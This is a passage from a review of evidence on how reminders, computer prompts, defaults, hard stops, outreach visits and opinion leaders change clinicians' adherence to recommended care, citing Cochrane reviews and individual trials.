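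Under the definition that Arditi and colleagues use, a reminder contains only information that the clinician already knew or could have looked up. It does not include new information about the patient, such as a laboratory result that is missing from the notes.

Two early trials, from 1976 and 1980, support the idea that reminders work by jogging doctors' memories rather than by teaching them. In each trial, the same doctors worked with reminders in some periods and without them in others. The researchers did not detect any improvement carrying over into the periods without reminders. If the doctors had learned a new habit, some of the gain should have remained. A health service that wants to keep the benefit of a reminder probably has to keep using it.

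A reminder does little for a clinician who remembers the recommendation but disagrees with it or has a more pressing concern. Kwan and colleagues give the example of a pop-up that lists the approved uses of a broad-spectrum antibiotic. A doctor who is worried that a very sick patient will get worse has not forgotten about antibiotic resistance in the wider population, but it matters less to her at that moment, so a reminder is unlikely to change her decision. Kwan and colleagues argue that hospitals often choose prompts because they are easy to install, without asking whether a prompt addresses the cause of the problem.

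Reminders also fail when the clinician or patient lacks the means to act. For example, a prompt to prescribe a drug does not help a patient who cannot afford it. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, mention the cost of medication as one such barrier.

In trials of computer-generated paper reminders, Arditi and colleagues found a median gain of 4.2 points where the trials served disadvantaged populations and 10.3 points in the others. Among the trials that measured baseline care, about 20% of disadvantaged patients received the recommended care at the start, compared with about 36% of patients in the other trials. Low baselines usually go with larger gains, so the smaller effect suggests that something other than forgetting was in the way. Arditi and colleagues suggest poor access to care and out-of-pocket costs. That explanation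 is plausible but unproven, because the two sets of trials may have differed in other ways.

### What the Cochrane reviews found

Cochrane has reviewed three kinds of reminder separately because they need different equipment. On-screen reminders appear in the computer system the clinician is using. For computer-generated paper reminders, a computer picks out the eligible patients and prints a note, usually for the front of the chart. For manual paper reminders, staff go through the records and write or attach the note themselves.

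| Kind of reminder | What the trials compared | Comparisons | Median gain in points (interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On screen | All comparisons | 32 | 4.2 (0.8 to 18.8) |
| Computer-generated, on paper | All comparisons | 40 | 6.8 (3.8 to 17.5) |
| Computer-generated, on paper | Reminder alone with usual care | 27 | 11.0 (5.4 to 20.0) |
| Computer-generated, on paper | Another strategy with and without the reminder | 13 | 4.0 (3.0 to 6.0) |
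| Manual, on paper | Reminder alone with usual care | 39 | 8.5 (2.5 to 20.6) |
| Manual, on paper | Another strategy with and without the reminder | 12 | 4.2 (−1.1 to 5.5) |

The on-screen figures come from Cochrane's *On screen point of care computer reminders to improve care and health*, a 2009 review of 28 studies. The median gain was similar for medication orders (3.3 points), vaccinations (3.8) and test orders (3.8). The reviewers also recalculated the median using only the most improved practice from each study. This method deliberately favors reminders, since in a study that measures ten practices, one will probably improve by chance, but the median rose only to 5.6 points (interquartile range 2.0 to 19.2).

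A quarter of the on-screen comparisons showed gains of almost 19 points or more. The reviewers found no feature of the reminders or their settings that reliably accompanied these larger gains, and concluded that improving reminders was still a matter of trial and error.

Paper reminders appear to work better than on-screen ones, but the comparison is unreliable. About 70% of the studies that Arditi and colleagues reviewed were published between 1980 and 2000, many described their methods poorly, and only 14 of the 40 comparisons reported baseline adherence. In those 14, the median gain was 3.9 points (interquartile range 0.5 to 7) after subtracting any change in the control group, close to the on-screen result.

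The median difference between groups at baseline was only 1 point, so correcting for it does not fully explain the lower figure of 3.9 points. Trials in disadvantaged populations had smaller gains, and they supplied half of the 14 comparisons behind that figure but only about a third of all the comparisons. So 3.9 points may be too low for an average clinic. The overall figure of 6.8 may be too high, because Arditi and colleagues could not rule out that small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

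Too few trials have directly compared on-screen advice with paper to show which works better. In *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues found one trial in which on-screen advice beat paper by 15.6 points and another that did not confirm the advantage.

For both kinds of paper reminder, the gain was much larger when the trial compared a reminder with usual care than when it added a reminder to another strategy. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the other strategy leaves less room for improvement. But adherence in the control groups was only slightly higher where clinicians already had another strategy (27.4%) than under usual care (21.8%). More than 70% of patients were still not receiving the recommended care, so limited room for improvement cannot explain much of the difference in gains. Another explanation, which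 Arditi and colleagues take from the on-screen review, is that researchers combine strategies when they expect a behaviour to be hard to change.

Cochrane's 2019 review, *The effect of manually-generated reminders delivered to providers on paper*, included 63 studies. It also compared manual reminders with other ways of improving care, such as reminders to patients. Adherence was a median of 7.9 points lower with manual reminders than with the alternatives, but the reviewers rated this evidence as low-certainty. They recommend using computerised reminders or reminders to patients where available. Manual reminders matter most in places that cannot afford electronic records.

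The reviewers rated the certainty of the main adherence results as moderate for both kinds of paper reminder compared with usual care. None of the trials in the two reviews of paper reminders reported on harms, so they cannot show whether the reminders led to unnecessary tests or distracted clinicians from other work.

### On-screen prompts in 122 trials

Kwan and colleagues updated the evidence on on-screen reminders to August 2019, comparing clinical decision support with usual care. In the 122 trials with usable data, which covered about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians, adherence rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6).

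| Behaviour | Trials | Mean gain in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | 68 | 4.4 (2.6 to 6.2) |
| Vaccination | 12 | 5.9 (4.1 to 7.7) |
| Ordering tests | 30 | 6.8 (4.9 to 8.6) |
| Documentation | 25 | 7.1 (5.4 to 8.9) |
| Other, such as referral to a specialist | 35 | 6.8 (5.0 to 8.6) |

The gains were similar across behaviours, and most of the confidence intervals overlapped. Prescribing improved least, perhaps because doctors more often have their own reasons for choosing a drug.

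The rise from 4.2 points in 2009 to 5.8 in 2020 does not show that prompts have improved, because the earlier figure is a median and the later one is a mean that includes gains of 10 to 62 points in the top quarter of trials. Kwan and colleagues also reanalysed the trials from the earlier review, so the two figures are partly based on the same trials.

The average gain is small compared with the gap in care. Adding 5.8 points to the median control group's adherence of 39.4% gives about 45%, so more than half of patients still go without the recommended care. Of every 100 eligible patients, about 61 would have missed out without a reminder, and only six of them receive the care because of it. When Kwan and colleagues used only the best outcome from each trial, the mean gain was 8.5 points (6.8 to 10.2), which would still leave 52 of the 100 without the care.

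Prompts should close much more of the gap than this if clinicians read every one and forgetting were the main reason for poor adherence. Clinicians probably fail to take in many of the prompts and also have reasons other than forgetting for not following the recommendation.

Kwan and colleagues call the effect "small to moderate". In an editorial published with the review, Sarkar and Samal call the current performance of these systems disappointing and want the field to change direction. They also point out that the review may have missed innovative systems that were difficult to randomise, because it included only controlled trials.

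### Do some prompts work better than others?

Kwan and colleagues tested whether particular features went with larger gains, and two features of the prompts themselves did:

- **Having to give a reason.** Gains were 4.8 points larger (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 9.6) where clinicians who declined the advice had to acknowledge it and record why.
- **Being able to act inside the prompt.** Gains were 4.4 points larger (0.9 to 7.9) where the clinician could carry out the recommendation from the prompt itself.

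Both results make sense. A doctor who must type a reason has to read the prompt before dismissing it, and declining takes at least as much effort as complying. A button that orders the overdue kidney test saves her from closing the message and searching for the test on another screen, by which time she may have forgotten it again.

However, these results come from comparisons across trials, so they have the same weakness as the meta-regressions of feedback. When several characteristics were analysed together, neither feature remained in the final model. The only characteristics that remained were low baseline adherence, which added 3.2 points, and paediatric settings, which added 13.6. Nobody has a good explanation for the advantage in paediatrics. Many of those trials took place at large university centres with well-established computer systems, but Kwan and colleagues found no link between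 such systems and larger effects.

Requiring clinicians to give reasons looks less promising in head-to-head trials. Van de Velde and colleagues collected 66 trials that compared two versions of decision support or tested an addition to it. Requiring clinicians to respond to the advice changed adherence by 0.1 points in the one trial with baseline data, and by a median of −2.0 points (interquartile range −2.9 to 8.0) in three others.

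Across trials of paper reminders, Arditi and colleagues found a median gain of 13.7 points for reminders with space for a response and 4.3 points for those without. They also cite a single trial from 1993, by Litzelman and colleagues, in which doctors who had to respond to reminders complied with cancer screening recommendations 8% more than doctors who did not have to.

Direct comparisons deserve more weight than comparisons across trials, but there are only a few here, and Van de Velde and colleagues rate their certainty as low. A health service might reasonably ask clinicians for reasons so that it can learn why they decline, but it should not count on this to raise adherence by an extra 5 points.

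The largest difference in the head-to-head trials was between advice that appears automatically and advice that the clinician has to request. In three trials, adherence was a median of 22.2 points higher with automatic advice (interquartile range 9.4 to 28.0). The certainty is low here too, but the result fits the theory well, because a doctor who has forgotten about a test will not think to ask for a reminder. Tailoring advice more closely to the patient also raised adherence, by 6.2 points in one trial and a median of 3.0 points in three others. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate.

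Arditi and colleagues found that two more features of paper reminders were associated with larger gains. Reminders that explained their advice had a median gain of 12.0 points, compared with 4.2 for those that did not. Reminders that cited an influential source, such as a national guideline, had a median gain of 20.0 points, compared with 5.4 for the rest, although only 11 comparisons involved such a source. These features might persuade some doctors who would otherwise disagree with the advice.

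If reminders work because they arrive at the moment of decision, reminders sent after the visit should do worse. Arditi and colleagues found almost no difference, with a median gain of 7.1 points for reminders during the visit and 6.0 for reminders at other times. This is weak evidence against the theory, because only five comparisons tested reminders at other times. Timing may also matter less for something like a screening test, which the doctor can still arrange the following week.

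### How often clinicians ignore prompts

A prompt can change a decision only if the clinician looks at it. Kouri and colleagues therefore measured uptake, the share of opportunities on which clinicians used a decision support system they were free to ignore. Average uptake was 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%) across 60 groups in 55 studies.

The figure depends on what researchers count:

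| What researchers counted | Average uptake (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Events, such as alerts that clinicians responded to | 26.1% (8.2% to 58.3%) |
| Patients or visits for which clinicians used the system | 32.9% (22.7% to 45.1%) |
| Clinicians who used the system at least once | 65.6% (43.6% to 82.4%) |

About a third of clinicians never used the system during the study. Uptake may actually be lower, because only 55 of the 443 otherwise eligible studies reported it, and researchers are probably more willing to report high figures than low ones.

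Low uptake could explain much of the small average effect. If a prompt changed practice only on the 34% of occasions when clinicians used it, an average gain of 5.8 points would mean a gain of about 17 points on those occasions. This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures come from different sets of trials and clinicians who choose to use a system may be more willing to change. Kouri and colleagues add that a prompt may have some effect even on clinicians who rarely use it, and that nobody has measured how much raising uptake would improve care.

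Kouri and colleagues found two practices associated with higher uptake. The first was checking beforehand that the records contained good enough data to produce the advice. When data are missing, the system gives poor recommendations or asks the clinician to type the information in, which takes time. The second was addressing other barriers to the recommended practice, which only seven of the 58 groups in this analysis had done. Neither practice concerns the prompt's wording or appearance. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and uptake still varied enormously after they allowed for these features.

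Clinicians also ignore prompts because they get so many. They may see the same warning for many patients, or several systems may interrupt them during one visit, and they gradually stop paying attention, a problem known as alert fatigue. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), from a US government patient safety website, notes that clinicians ignore many warnings, especially those that seem clinically unimportant.

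Ignoring warnings can be a sensible response. If one warning in 20 matters, a doctor who closes them all unread is right 19 times out of 20 and saves time, but she misses the one that would have prevented an injury. Making that warning more prominent helps only until other warnings become equally prominent.

Kwan and colleagues found that only 19 of 129 trials mentioned alert fatigue in their design. Gains were 1.7 points larger in those trials than in the others, but the confidence interval (−3.5 to 6.8) is too wide to show whether considering alert fatigue helped.

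Trials of single prompts may also overstate the benefit of adding another. A trial of a new vaccination prompt measures the additional vaccinations, but usually not the drug warnings that doctors now overlook because they have one more message to close. Kwan and colleagues warn that an unhelpful alert can undermine other prompts in the same hospital, and that alerts may contribute to burnout and dissatisfaction with record systems.

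Better software may not make reminders much more effective. In 2020, Kwan and colleagues predicted that prompts based on machine learning would have similarly modest effects, because clinicians would still have to act on the advice, however good the algorithm. But a system that interrupts clinicians less often and gives more relevant advice might hold their attention better.

### Defaults and hard stops

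A clinician can ignore an ordinary prompt, and if she agrees with it she must still carry out the recommended action herself. Two other designs change this, and neither depends on her memory. With a default, the recommended action goes ahead unless she cancels it. With a hard stop, the computer blocks any order it classes as unsafe.

A trial at two hospitals in the University of Pennsylvania's health system compared two ways to get doctors to follow a recommendation to screen patients for hepatitis C, a liver infection that modern drugs clear in more than 95% of those treated. The hospitals already had a pop-up alert that prompted doctors to order the test. The new system included the test in the admission orders for eligible patients by default, so doctors had to act only if they did not want it. The hospitals switched to the new system at different times, which is called a stepped-wedge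 design.

ConsultantLive, a medical news site, reports that the share of patients who completed the test was 31.8 percentage points higher with the default (95% confidence interval 29.7 to 33.8). Penn Today's *No-click system doubles hepatitis C screening orders* reports a rise of about 38 points, from 42% to roughly 80%, but this probably refers to tests ordered, and hospitals do not complete every test ordered. The control group had an alert, so the result measures the gain from replacing a prompt with a default, not the gain over doing nothing. The study included only two hospitals, so an unrelated change at one of them could have affected the result.

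If doctors overlook a default, a patient may get a test that is unnecessary or that nobody has discussed with them, rather than miss a useful test as they might with an overlooked prompt. This matters little for a single blood test that is appropriate for nearly everyone in the group, but it would matter more for a drug with serious side effects. Defaults also cannot help with practices that do not begin with an order, such as talking to a patient about smoking.

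In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of a "nearly hard stop" meant to keep doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can be dangerous. The stop blocked the order, and a doctor who still wanted it had to take further steps, usually a call to the pharmacy.

The block made doctors much less likely to reorder the drug. According to Penn Medicine, they did not reorder it within ten minutes after 57.2% of the alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the university's review board halted the trial after six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. The trial had only 342 alerts across both groups, so the risk of such delays was not remote.

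Penn Medicine's announcement states that none of the four patients came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". He may have counted the delay itself as a harm. The main outcome doesn't show whether patients were harmed, because it records only whether the doctor gave up on the order, and for some patients giving up was the wrong decision.

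Each of these two results comes from a single trial within one university's health system and concerns a practice that suits the design, so they do not show that defaults and hard stops generally add 30 or 40 points. Some ordinary prompts have also achieved very large gains. Still, changing what happens when a busy doctor does nothing plausibly has more effect than giving her another message to read.

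Which design to use depends on how often the recommendation is wrong for the individual patient. A default suits an action that is nearly always right and does little harm when it is wrong, while a hard stop suits an order that is almost never right. Before it blocks anything, a hospital can estimate how often the recommendation is wrong by running an ordinary prompt for a few months, asking doctors to record why they override it, and checking how many of their reasons were good.

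## How much do outreach visits and opinion leaders change practice?

Outreach visits typically raise adherence by about 5 percentage points. The typical gain in trials of opinion leaders is about 10 points, but there are far fewer of these trials, and most combined opinion leaders with other strategies. Both approaches rely on a person who can ask clinicians why they don't follow a recommendation and respond to their answers, which a printed report or a pop-up cannot do. Outreach visitors come from outside the practice with prepared material, while opinion leaders already work alongside the people they hope to influence.

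### What happens in an outreach visit

Academic detailing takes its name and much of its method from "detailers", the sales representatives of drug companies. The United States had about 28,000 detailers, or one for every ten office-based doctors, according to *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making* (Soumerai and Avorn, 1990). Their visits usually gave a doctor five to eight minutes of sales talk. The visits seemed to work, because in one large survey primary care doctors' beliefs about several drugs were closer to the companies' claims than to the scientific evidence. Soumerai and Avorn wanted universities to use the same techniques to improve prescribing.

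Before an outreach visit, the organisers choose a specific decision to change, such as prescribing a particular painkiller, and interview doctors to find out why they make it. Some doctors did not know how propoxyphene, a painkiller with a poor balance of benefit and risk, compared with aspirin. Evidence might persuade them, but it would do little for a doctor who prescribes strong painkillers because her patients demand them. She needs a way to handle those requests.

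The visitor asks the doctor about her practice and adapts the message to her answers. Good visitors also raise the arguments against their advice. At one teaching hospital, doctors preferred the antibiotic tobramycin to gentamicin because they believed a marketing claim that it damaged the kidneys less. Soumerai and Avorn brought up the claim themselves and cited studies that found no meaningful difference.

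The visitor repeats a few main points, leaves an illustrated leaflet and suggests an alternative to the practice being discouraged. For example, visitors suggested regular walking instead of a drug of doubtful value for patients with leg pain from poor circulation, and doctors received a leaflet on which they could write an "exercise prescription". On a later visit, the visitor asks how the change is going, praises progress and discusses difficult cases.

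Visitors need some training, but not much. Soumerai and Avorn mostly used pharmacists who were junior university staff. The pharmacists studied a manual and then had about two days of formal training, during which they watched videotapes of a former sales representative dealing with a doctor who acted hostile, then indifferent, then receptive. They practised on one another for half a day and tried out their presentation on randomly chosen local doctors before the study began.

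### An early trial

In *Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach*, Avorn and Soumerai (1983) tested outreach visits in a randomised trial in four American states. Pharmacists made two short visits to doctors who often prescribed three kinds of drug: propoxyphene, the costly antibiotic cephalexin, and drugs that are supposed to widen the brain's blood vessels. The pharmacists represented a medical school and had nothing to sell, and 92% of the doctors assigned visits agreed to meet them.

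Doctors in the visited group reduced their use of these drugs by 14%, in relative terms, compared with the control group. In follow-up analyses, the effect did not vary with a doctor's age, specialty or previous level of prescribing. Doctors who had a second visit changed about twice as much, but doctors who make time for a second visit may be readier to change anyway, so the visit itself may not explain all of the extra change.

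The same two researchers developed the method, ran the trial and went on to promote the method. The case for outreach visits therefore depends on whether other teams got similar results.

### What the Cochrane review of visits found

Many other teams found an effect. *Educational outreach visits* (O'Brien, Rogers and colleagues, 2007), a Cochrane review, covers 69 randomised trials involving more than 15,000 health professionals. Its main estimate uses 28 of these trials, which made 34 comparisons between a strategy that included visits and no strategy. It excludes trials with a high risk of bias or without baseline data.

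The median gain was 5.6 points (interquartile range 3.0 to 9.0). Three quarters of the comparisons found a gain of at least about 3 points, so an ordinary visiting programme has a good chance of improving practice somewhat. Many of the programmes combined visits with other strategies, so the visits alone may not account for the whole gain.

In another 18 comparisons, the outcome was a quantity instead of a yes-or-no result, and the median relative improvement was 21% (interquartile range 11% to 41%).

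Eight trials compared programmes that included outreach visits against another strategy, usually audit and feedback. The programmes with visits did better, but SUPPORT Summaries (2016), a series that condenses health research for policymakers in low-income countries, describes the differences as small and similar to those between visits and no strategy. The similarity is odd because feedback also has some effect, which should have made the differences smaller. Feedback may have had little effect in these trials, or there may be too few trials to tell.

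There is less evidence that patients benefited. Twelve trials reported patient outcomes, and most were inconclusive even where practice had improved, probably because they were too small. Most trials followed clinicians for only a short time. Most took place in community practices, and nearly all were in wealthy countries, with only three in middle-income countries.

### Prescribing and other practices

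Gains varied much less for prescribing than for other practices. The median gain was 4.8 points for prescribing (interquartile range 3.0 to 6.5) and 6.0 points for other practices (3.6 to 16.0), based on 17 comparisons each.

A typical outreach visit changed other practices about as much as prescribing, but a few programmes aimed at other practices did very well. The medians are only 1.2 points apart and the lower quartiles less than a point apart, while the upper quartile is 6.5 points for prescribing and 16.0 for other practices.

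O'Brien and colleagues used meta-regression to test eight possible explanations for the variation. With only 31 comparisons, about four per explanation, they found no convincing evidence for any of the eight, so any account of the variation is partly guesswork.

One plausible explanation is that prescribing trials are more alike. In each, a visitor asks a doctor to make a familiar decision differently, and the doctor can do so with the next patient. The other category includes smoking advice, preventive care and the long-term management of asthma, diabetes and heart risk. Some of these take extra time or staff, so the result may depend on what else the programme provides. In one trial, adding a prevention coordinator to outreach visits improved care for patients at risk of heart disease by 39% compared with visits alone.

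Measurement could also contribute. Researchers can often count prescriptions from pharmacy or insurance records, but they may have to rely on a doctor's notes to find out whether she gave advice about smoking. Some of the gains may therefore come from better note-keeping.

The contrast may also be partly due to chance. With 17 comparisons in each group, only about four lie above the upper quartile, so two or three unusual programmes could shift that quartile considerably. The much more varied results of later prescribing trials make this more likely.

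### Trials since 2007

Cochrane's search ended in March 2007. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) covers the period from then to the end of 2022 and includes 118 studies, all on prescribing. Only 38 were randomised trials and 56 had no control group, so its estimates come from the 36 studies with the lowest risk of bias, 32 of which were randomised.

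| Studies with a lower risk of bias | Outcomes | Median gain in points (interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 4.0 (0.3 to 11.3) |
| Randomised trials | 50 | 4.7 (0.9 to 17.4) |
| Visits to individual clinicians | 28 | 6.8 (0.2 to 20.0) |
| Visits to groups, to both, or not specified | 29 | 3.0 (0.5 to 7.2) |
| Visits without another strategy | 21 | 1.6 (0.0 to 12.6) |
| Antibiotics | 10 | 6.5 (2.6 to 10.0) |
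| Heart and circulation drugs | 12 | 6.5 (1.2 to 15.0) |
| Mental health drugs | 13 | 0.9 (−0.6 to 3.7) |

The typical effect has hardly changed, although doctors can now look up drug information far more easily than they could in the 1980s and 1990s. The median is 4.7 points in the newer randomised trials, compared with 4.8 for prescribing in the Cochrane review.

The effects, however, vary much more than before, and about a quarter of the outcomes barely improved. This is partly because Rome and colleagues counted up to four outcomes from one study as separate results, but results also differed greatly between trials. In Nepal, trained visitors held four monthly sessions of less than half an hour with primary care providers, and adherence to guidelines on treating childhood diarrhoea rose by 48.5 points. In Lisbon, a programme of individual sessions lasting 15 to 20 minutes targeted doctors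 in 38 clinics, and their prescribing of anti-inflammatory and stomach drugs did not change significantly. Neither programme included another strategy.

Visits had little effect on the prescribing of mental health drugs. Two of the trials, in Ontario and Connecticut, tested whether visits reduced antipsychotic use in about 40 nursing homes each, and neither found a significant change. This may be because nursing homes that give fewer sedating drugs need other ways to look after agitated residents, and visits to prescribers don't provide the staff for this. The explanation is tentative because none of the differences between the medians in the table was statistically significant.

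The same caution applies to comparing individual and group visits. Prescribing improved significantly for 69% of outcomes when visitors met clinicians individually and for 42% otherwise. Individual visits could plausibly work better because they make it easier to discuss a doctor's own reasons for prescribing. However, the number of significant results depends on the size of the trials as well as the size of the effect. Three older trials in the Cochrane review compared the two formats directly, with mixed results. The evidence does not show that health services should avoid group visits.

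Several people who worked on this review have an interest in its conclusion. Jerry Avorn is one of them, and others work at Alosa Health, an organisation that runs outreach visits. Avorn (2024) acknowledges, in conference slides, support from the visiting service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The team did not register its methods in advance. However, the review's median is slightly lower than Cochrane's, and the team reports the disappointing results openly, so there is no obvious sign that these interests inflated the estimate.

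### How researchers find opinion leaders

Opinion leaders already have their colleagues' trust, which outreach visitors have to earn in a few minutes. Flodgren and colleagues explain that opinion leaders' influence comes from competence, approachability and sharing the group's norms, whatever their job title. Opinion leaders are also at the centre of the network through which colleagues exchange advice. Soumerai and Avorn describe a programme in which influential doctors taught colleagues about arthritis informally, when those colleagues came to them for advice about a related problem. Doctors who ask for help are presumably more willing to listen than those who have been sent a guideline.

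Since the strategy depends on peers' respect, researchers need to find out whom the peers respect. They have four main methods:

- In the sociometric method, all members of a group fill in a questionnaire about which colleagues influence them, and researchers recruit those with the most nominations.
- In the informant method, researchers ask a few well-placed people who the influential colleagues are.
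- In the self-designating method, professionals rate their own influence.
- In the observation method, an independent observer watches the group at work.

Fifteen of the 24 trials that Flodgren and colleagues reviewed used only the sociometric method, and seven used only something equivalent to the informant method. The sociometric method fits the theory best, but only 30% to 67% of recipients answered its questionnaire. Those who didn't answer may take advice from people other than the leaders the respondents named.

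Different methods of identifying opinion leaders pick out different people, but the median gain was 10 points in trials with the sociometric method and 11 in trials with the informant method. No trial has compared the methods directly, so the choice of method may matter little, or differences between the trials may hide its effect.

A hospital may need different opinion leaders for different clinical subjects, because doctors do not necessarily ask the same colleague about asthma and about surgery. Leaders also change over time, so a long programme may have to identify them again.

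### What the trials of opinion leaders found

Eighteen of the 24 trials contributed to the main estimate, a median gain of 10.8 points (interquartile range 3.5 to 14.6). The table also gives the results according to what the control group received:

| What the trials compared | Trials | Median gain in points (interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 18 | 10.8 (3.5 to 14.6) |
| Leaders alone with no strategy | 5 | 9.15 (−0.3 to 15) |
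| Leaders alone with one other strategy | 2 | 13.8 (range 12 to 15.5) |
| Leaders plus other strategies with the same strategies | 5 | 7.1 (−1.4 to 19) |
| Leaders plus other strategies with no strategy | 10 | 10.25 (0.6 to 15.75) |

The reviewers rate the certainty of all these results as moderate. The 2011 version of the review found a gain of 12 points, so adding six trials changed the estimate very little.

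The 7.1-point figure is the relevant one for a hospital that already sends out feedback and is considering recruiting opinion leaders. The range also matters, because at least one of the five trials found no benefit. With so few trials, each end of the range depends on one or two results.

The comparison of opinion leaders with a single other strategy has the highest median effect but the least evidence, with only two trials. One of them compared opinion leaders with lectures for nurses on urinary catheter care, in six wards at one hospital in Hong Kong.

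The trial by Althabe and colleagues in Argentina and Uruguay shows how hard it is to credit opinion leaders with a result. The use of oxytocin rose by 67.5 points, far above the typical gain for any of these strategies. Flodgren and colleagues count the trial as one of opinion leaders, but Rome and colleagues count it as one of outreach visits because the leaders trained birth attendants individually. The hospitals also received feedback and put up reminders, so the trial combined all four strategies and nobody can tell how much each contributed. The large gain also slightly raises the medians in both reviews.

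### Opinion leaders against feedback

The best-known test of opinion leaders is the other trial that compared them with a single strategy. *Opinion Leaders vs Audit and Feedback to Implement Practice Guidelines* (Lomas, Enkin and colleagues, 1991) studied women in Ontario who had previously given birth by caesarean section. A guideline recommended that more of these women attempt a vaginal birth (a trial of labour) instead of planning another caesarean.

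In surveys about a national statement recommending fewer caesareans, at least 87% of Ontario obstetricians knew of the statement and more than 80% agreed with it, but only a third reported changing their practice as a result. Lack of awareness was therefore not the main obstacle to change.

The trial involved 76 doctors in 16 community hospitals. In one group, local opinion leaders taught their colleagues about the guideline. A second group received audit and feedback, and a third served as the control. After 24 months, the researchers examined the records of all 3,552 eligible women.

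Feedback made no difference to the rate of attempted or completed vaginal births. Where opinion leaders had taught the doctors, 46% more women attempted a vaginal birth than in the control group, and 85% more had one. The overall caesarean rate fell only in this group, and hospital stays were shorter. The researchers found no harm to patients attributable to the strategy.

These are relative increases from low starting rates. In absolute terms, Flodgren and colleagues estimate the advantage of opinion leaders over feedback at about 15 percentage points, which is still one of the larger effects in this field.

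The result fits the idea that a respected colleague can address concerns that keep clinicians from changing their practice. An obstetrician who agrees with the guideline may still worry about a dangerous complication during labour. A feedback report shows her that her caesarean rate is high but does not address that worry. A colleague who manages such births can explain how she decides which women are suitable and what she does when labour goes wrong. However, the trial did not test this explanation, and feedback typically improves practice by under 3 points, so its failure here is not very surprising.

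The analysis did not allow for clustering, although there were about 222 women per hospital. Clustering makes the result less precise than it would be if the 3,552 women had been allocated individually. With an intracluster correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be about 12, and the sample would provide only as much information as about 295 individually allocated women across three groups. With a correlation of 0.01, the effective sample would be about 1,100. In either case, a difference of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true difference could be considerably smaller or larger. Flodgren and colleagues decline to report a P value for the observed difference.

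### Where opinion leaders made less difference

Opinion leaders do not always change riskier decisions. Soumerai, McLaughlin and Gurwitz (1998) tested the use of opinion leaders and feedback to improve the treatment of heart attacks. Hospitals with the programme adopted aspirin and beta-blockers faster, and these drugs are cheap and fairly safe. But the programme did not increase elderly patients' treatment with clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause serious bleeding.

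Before the trial, 73% of eligible elderly patients already received the drugs, and doctors may have had good reasons for not treating the rest. Nearly two thirds of the untreated patients were over 85, had other severe illnesses or had arrived at least six hours after the attack began. An opinion leader who knows medicine well might agree with leaving many of them untreated.

The programme also made no clear difference to the routine use of lidocaine to prevent abnormal heart rhythms, an outdated practice that fell by about half in both groups.

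Patients may also want something different from what the leaders recommend. In a Canadian trial, leaders among labour nurses tried to reduce the use of epidurals. Flodgren and colleagues point out that many women regard an epidural as better care, so persuading the nurses may not make epidurals less common. In another trial, on examining lymph nodes in colon cancer, an expert lectured both groups just before the local leaders started work. Practice improved greatly in both groups, so the leaders had little room to improve it further.

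Some apparent failures may reflect the leaders' own priorities. A 1980 trial on rheumatoid arthritis measured 14 outcomes, and Flodgren and colleagues suggest that the leaders concentrated on the outcomes they thought important and neglected others. That would lower the median even if the leaders had chosen sensibly.

### What opinion leaders actually do

Published reports often leave out details that a hospital would need to copy a successful programme. Sixteen of the 24 trials did not report how often the opinion leaders met their colleagues. In many, it is unclear whether the leaders gave lectures, spoke to people individually or did both. The programmes lasted from one week to 18 months, with a median of seven months.

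Advocates of using opinion leaders often argue that leaders work best when they teach informally, and that an official role in workshops or mailings weakens their influence. Flodgren and colleagues planned to test this but could not, because the studies they reviewed described the interventions in too little detail.

Opinion leaders may have more influence when they talk to colleagues personally, although three trials are not enough to settle the matter. In these trials, the leaders only signed summaries of evidence that researchers faxed to each patient's doctor. Two of the trials found no effect. The third found an effect, but its programme also included reminders and education for patients.

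Teams of opinion leaders may work better than single leaders. The median gain was 11 points (interquartile range 9.15 to 42.1) in three trials that used teams from several professions, and 8.1 points (−0.75 to 13) in 11 trials with single leaders. A team can reach nurses and midwives as well as doctors, and it can continue when one member leaves. But one of the three team trials, by Althabe and colleagues, had an unusually large effect and included many other components, and no trial has compared a team with a single leader.

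### How far to trust the estimates for opinion leaders

Flodgren and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be high in nine trials, moderate in four and low in 11. The weaker trials do not seem to have inflated the result, since the median gain was 11.5 points in the trials with a low risk of bias and 11.0 in the rest.

The problem is more serious for leaders used alone, because the five trials that tested them without any other strategy are the same five that ignored clustering. Three of these trials contribute to the median of 9.15 points for leaders alone, and the other two are the only ones that compared leaders with a single other strategy. The medians may still be about right, but readers cannot tell which of the individual results are larger than chance would produce, and the evidence that leaders work on their own is weaker than its moderate rating suggests.

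Some of the participants were probably unusually willing to change. Only 8% of eligible doctors joined one asthma trial, 30% of eligible nurses joined a trial on children's pain, and fewer than half of eligible hospitals joined a trial on chest pain caused by heart disease. An ordinary hospital would also have to work with the kind of people who declined. Seventeen of the 24 trials took place in hospitals, where colleagues see one another daily, so opinion leaders may have less influence over family doctors who work mostly alone.

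Most trials did not measure whether patients benefited. Among the five that reported patient outcomes on a scale, the asthma trial found about one fewer emergency visit per child every four years. Parents reported these visits, and the researchers checked only 6% of the reports against records. The other four trials found no meaningful improvement in cancer pain, diabetes control, recovery from whiplash or the time patients went without fluids before surgery.

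None of the 24 trials reported what the leaders cost. That cost would include the questionnaire, the leaders' training and the hours they spend away from their own patients. A gain of 10 points would be good value if it took only a few informal conversations, but the trials did not report how many it took.

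## Can the strategies be ranked, and do combinations work better?

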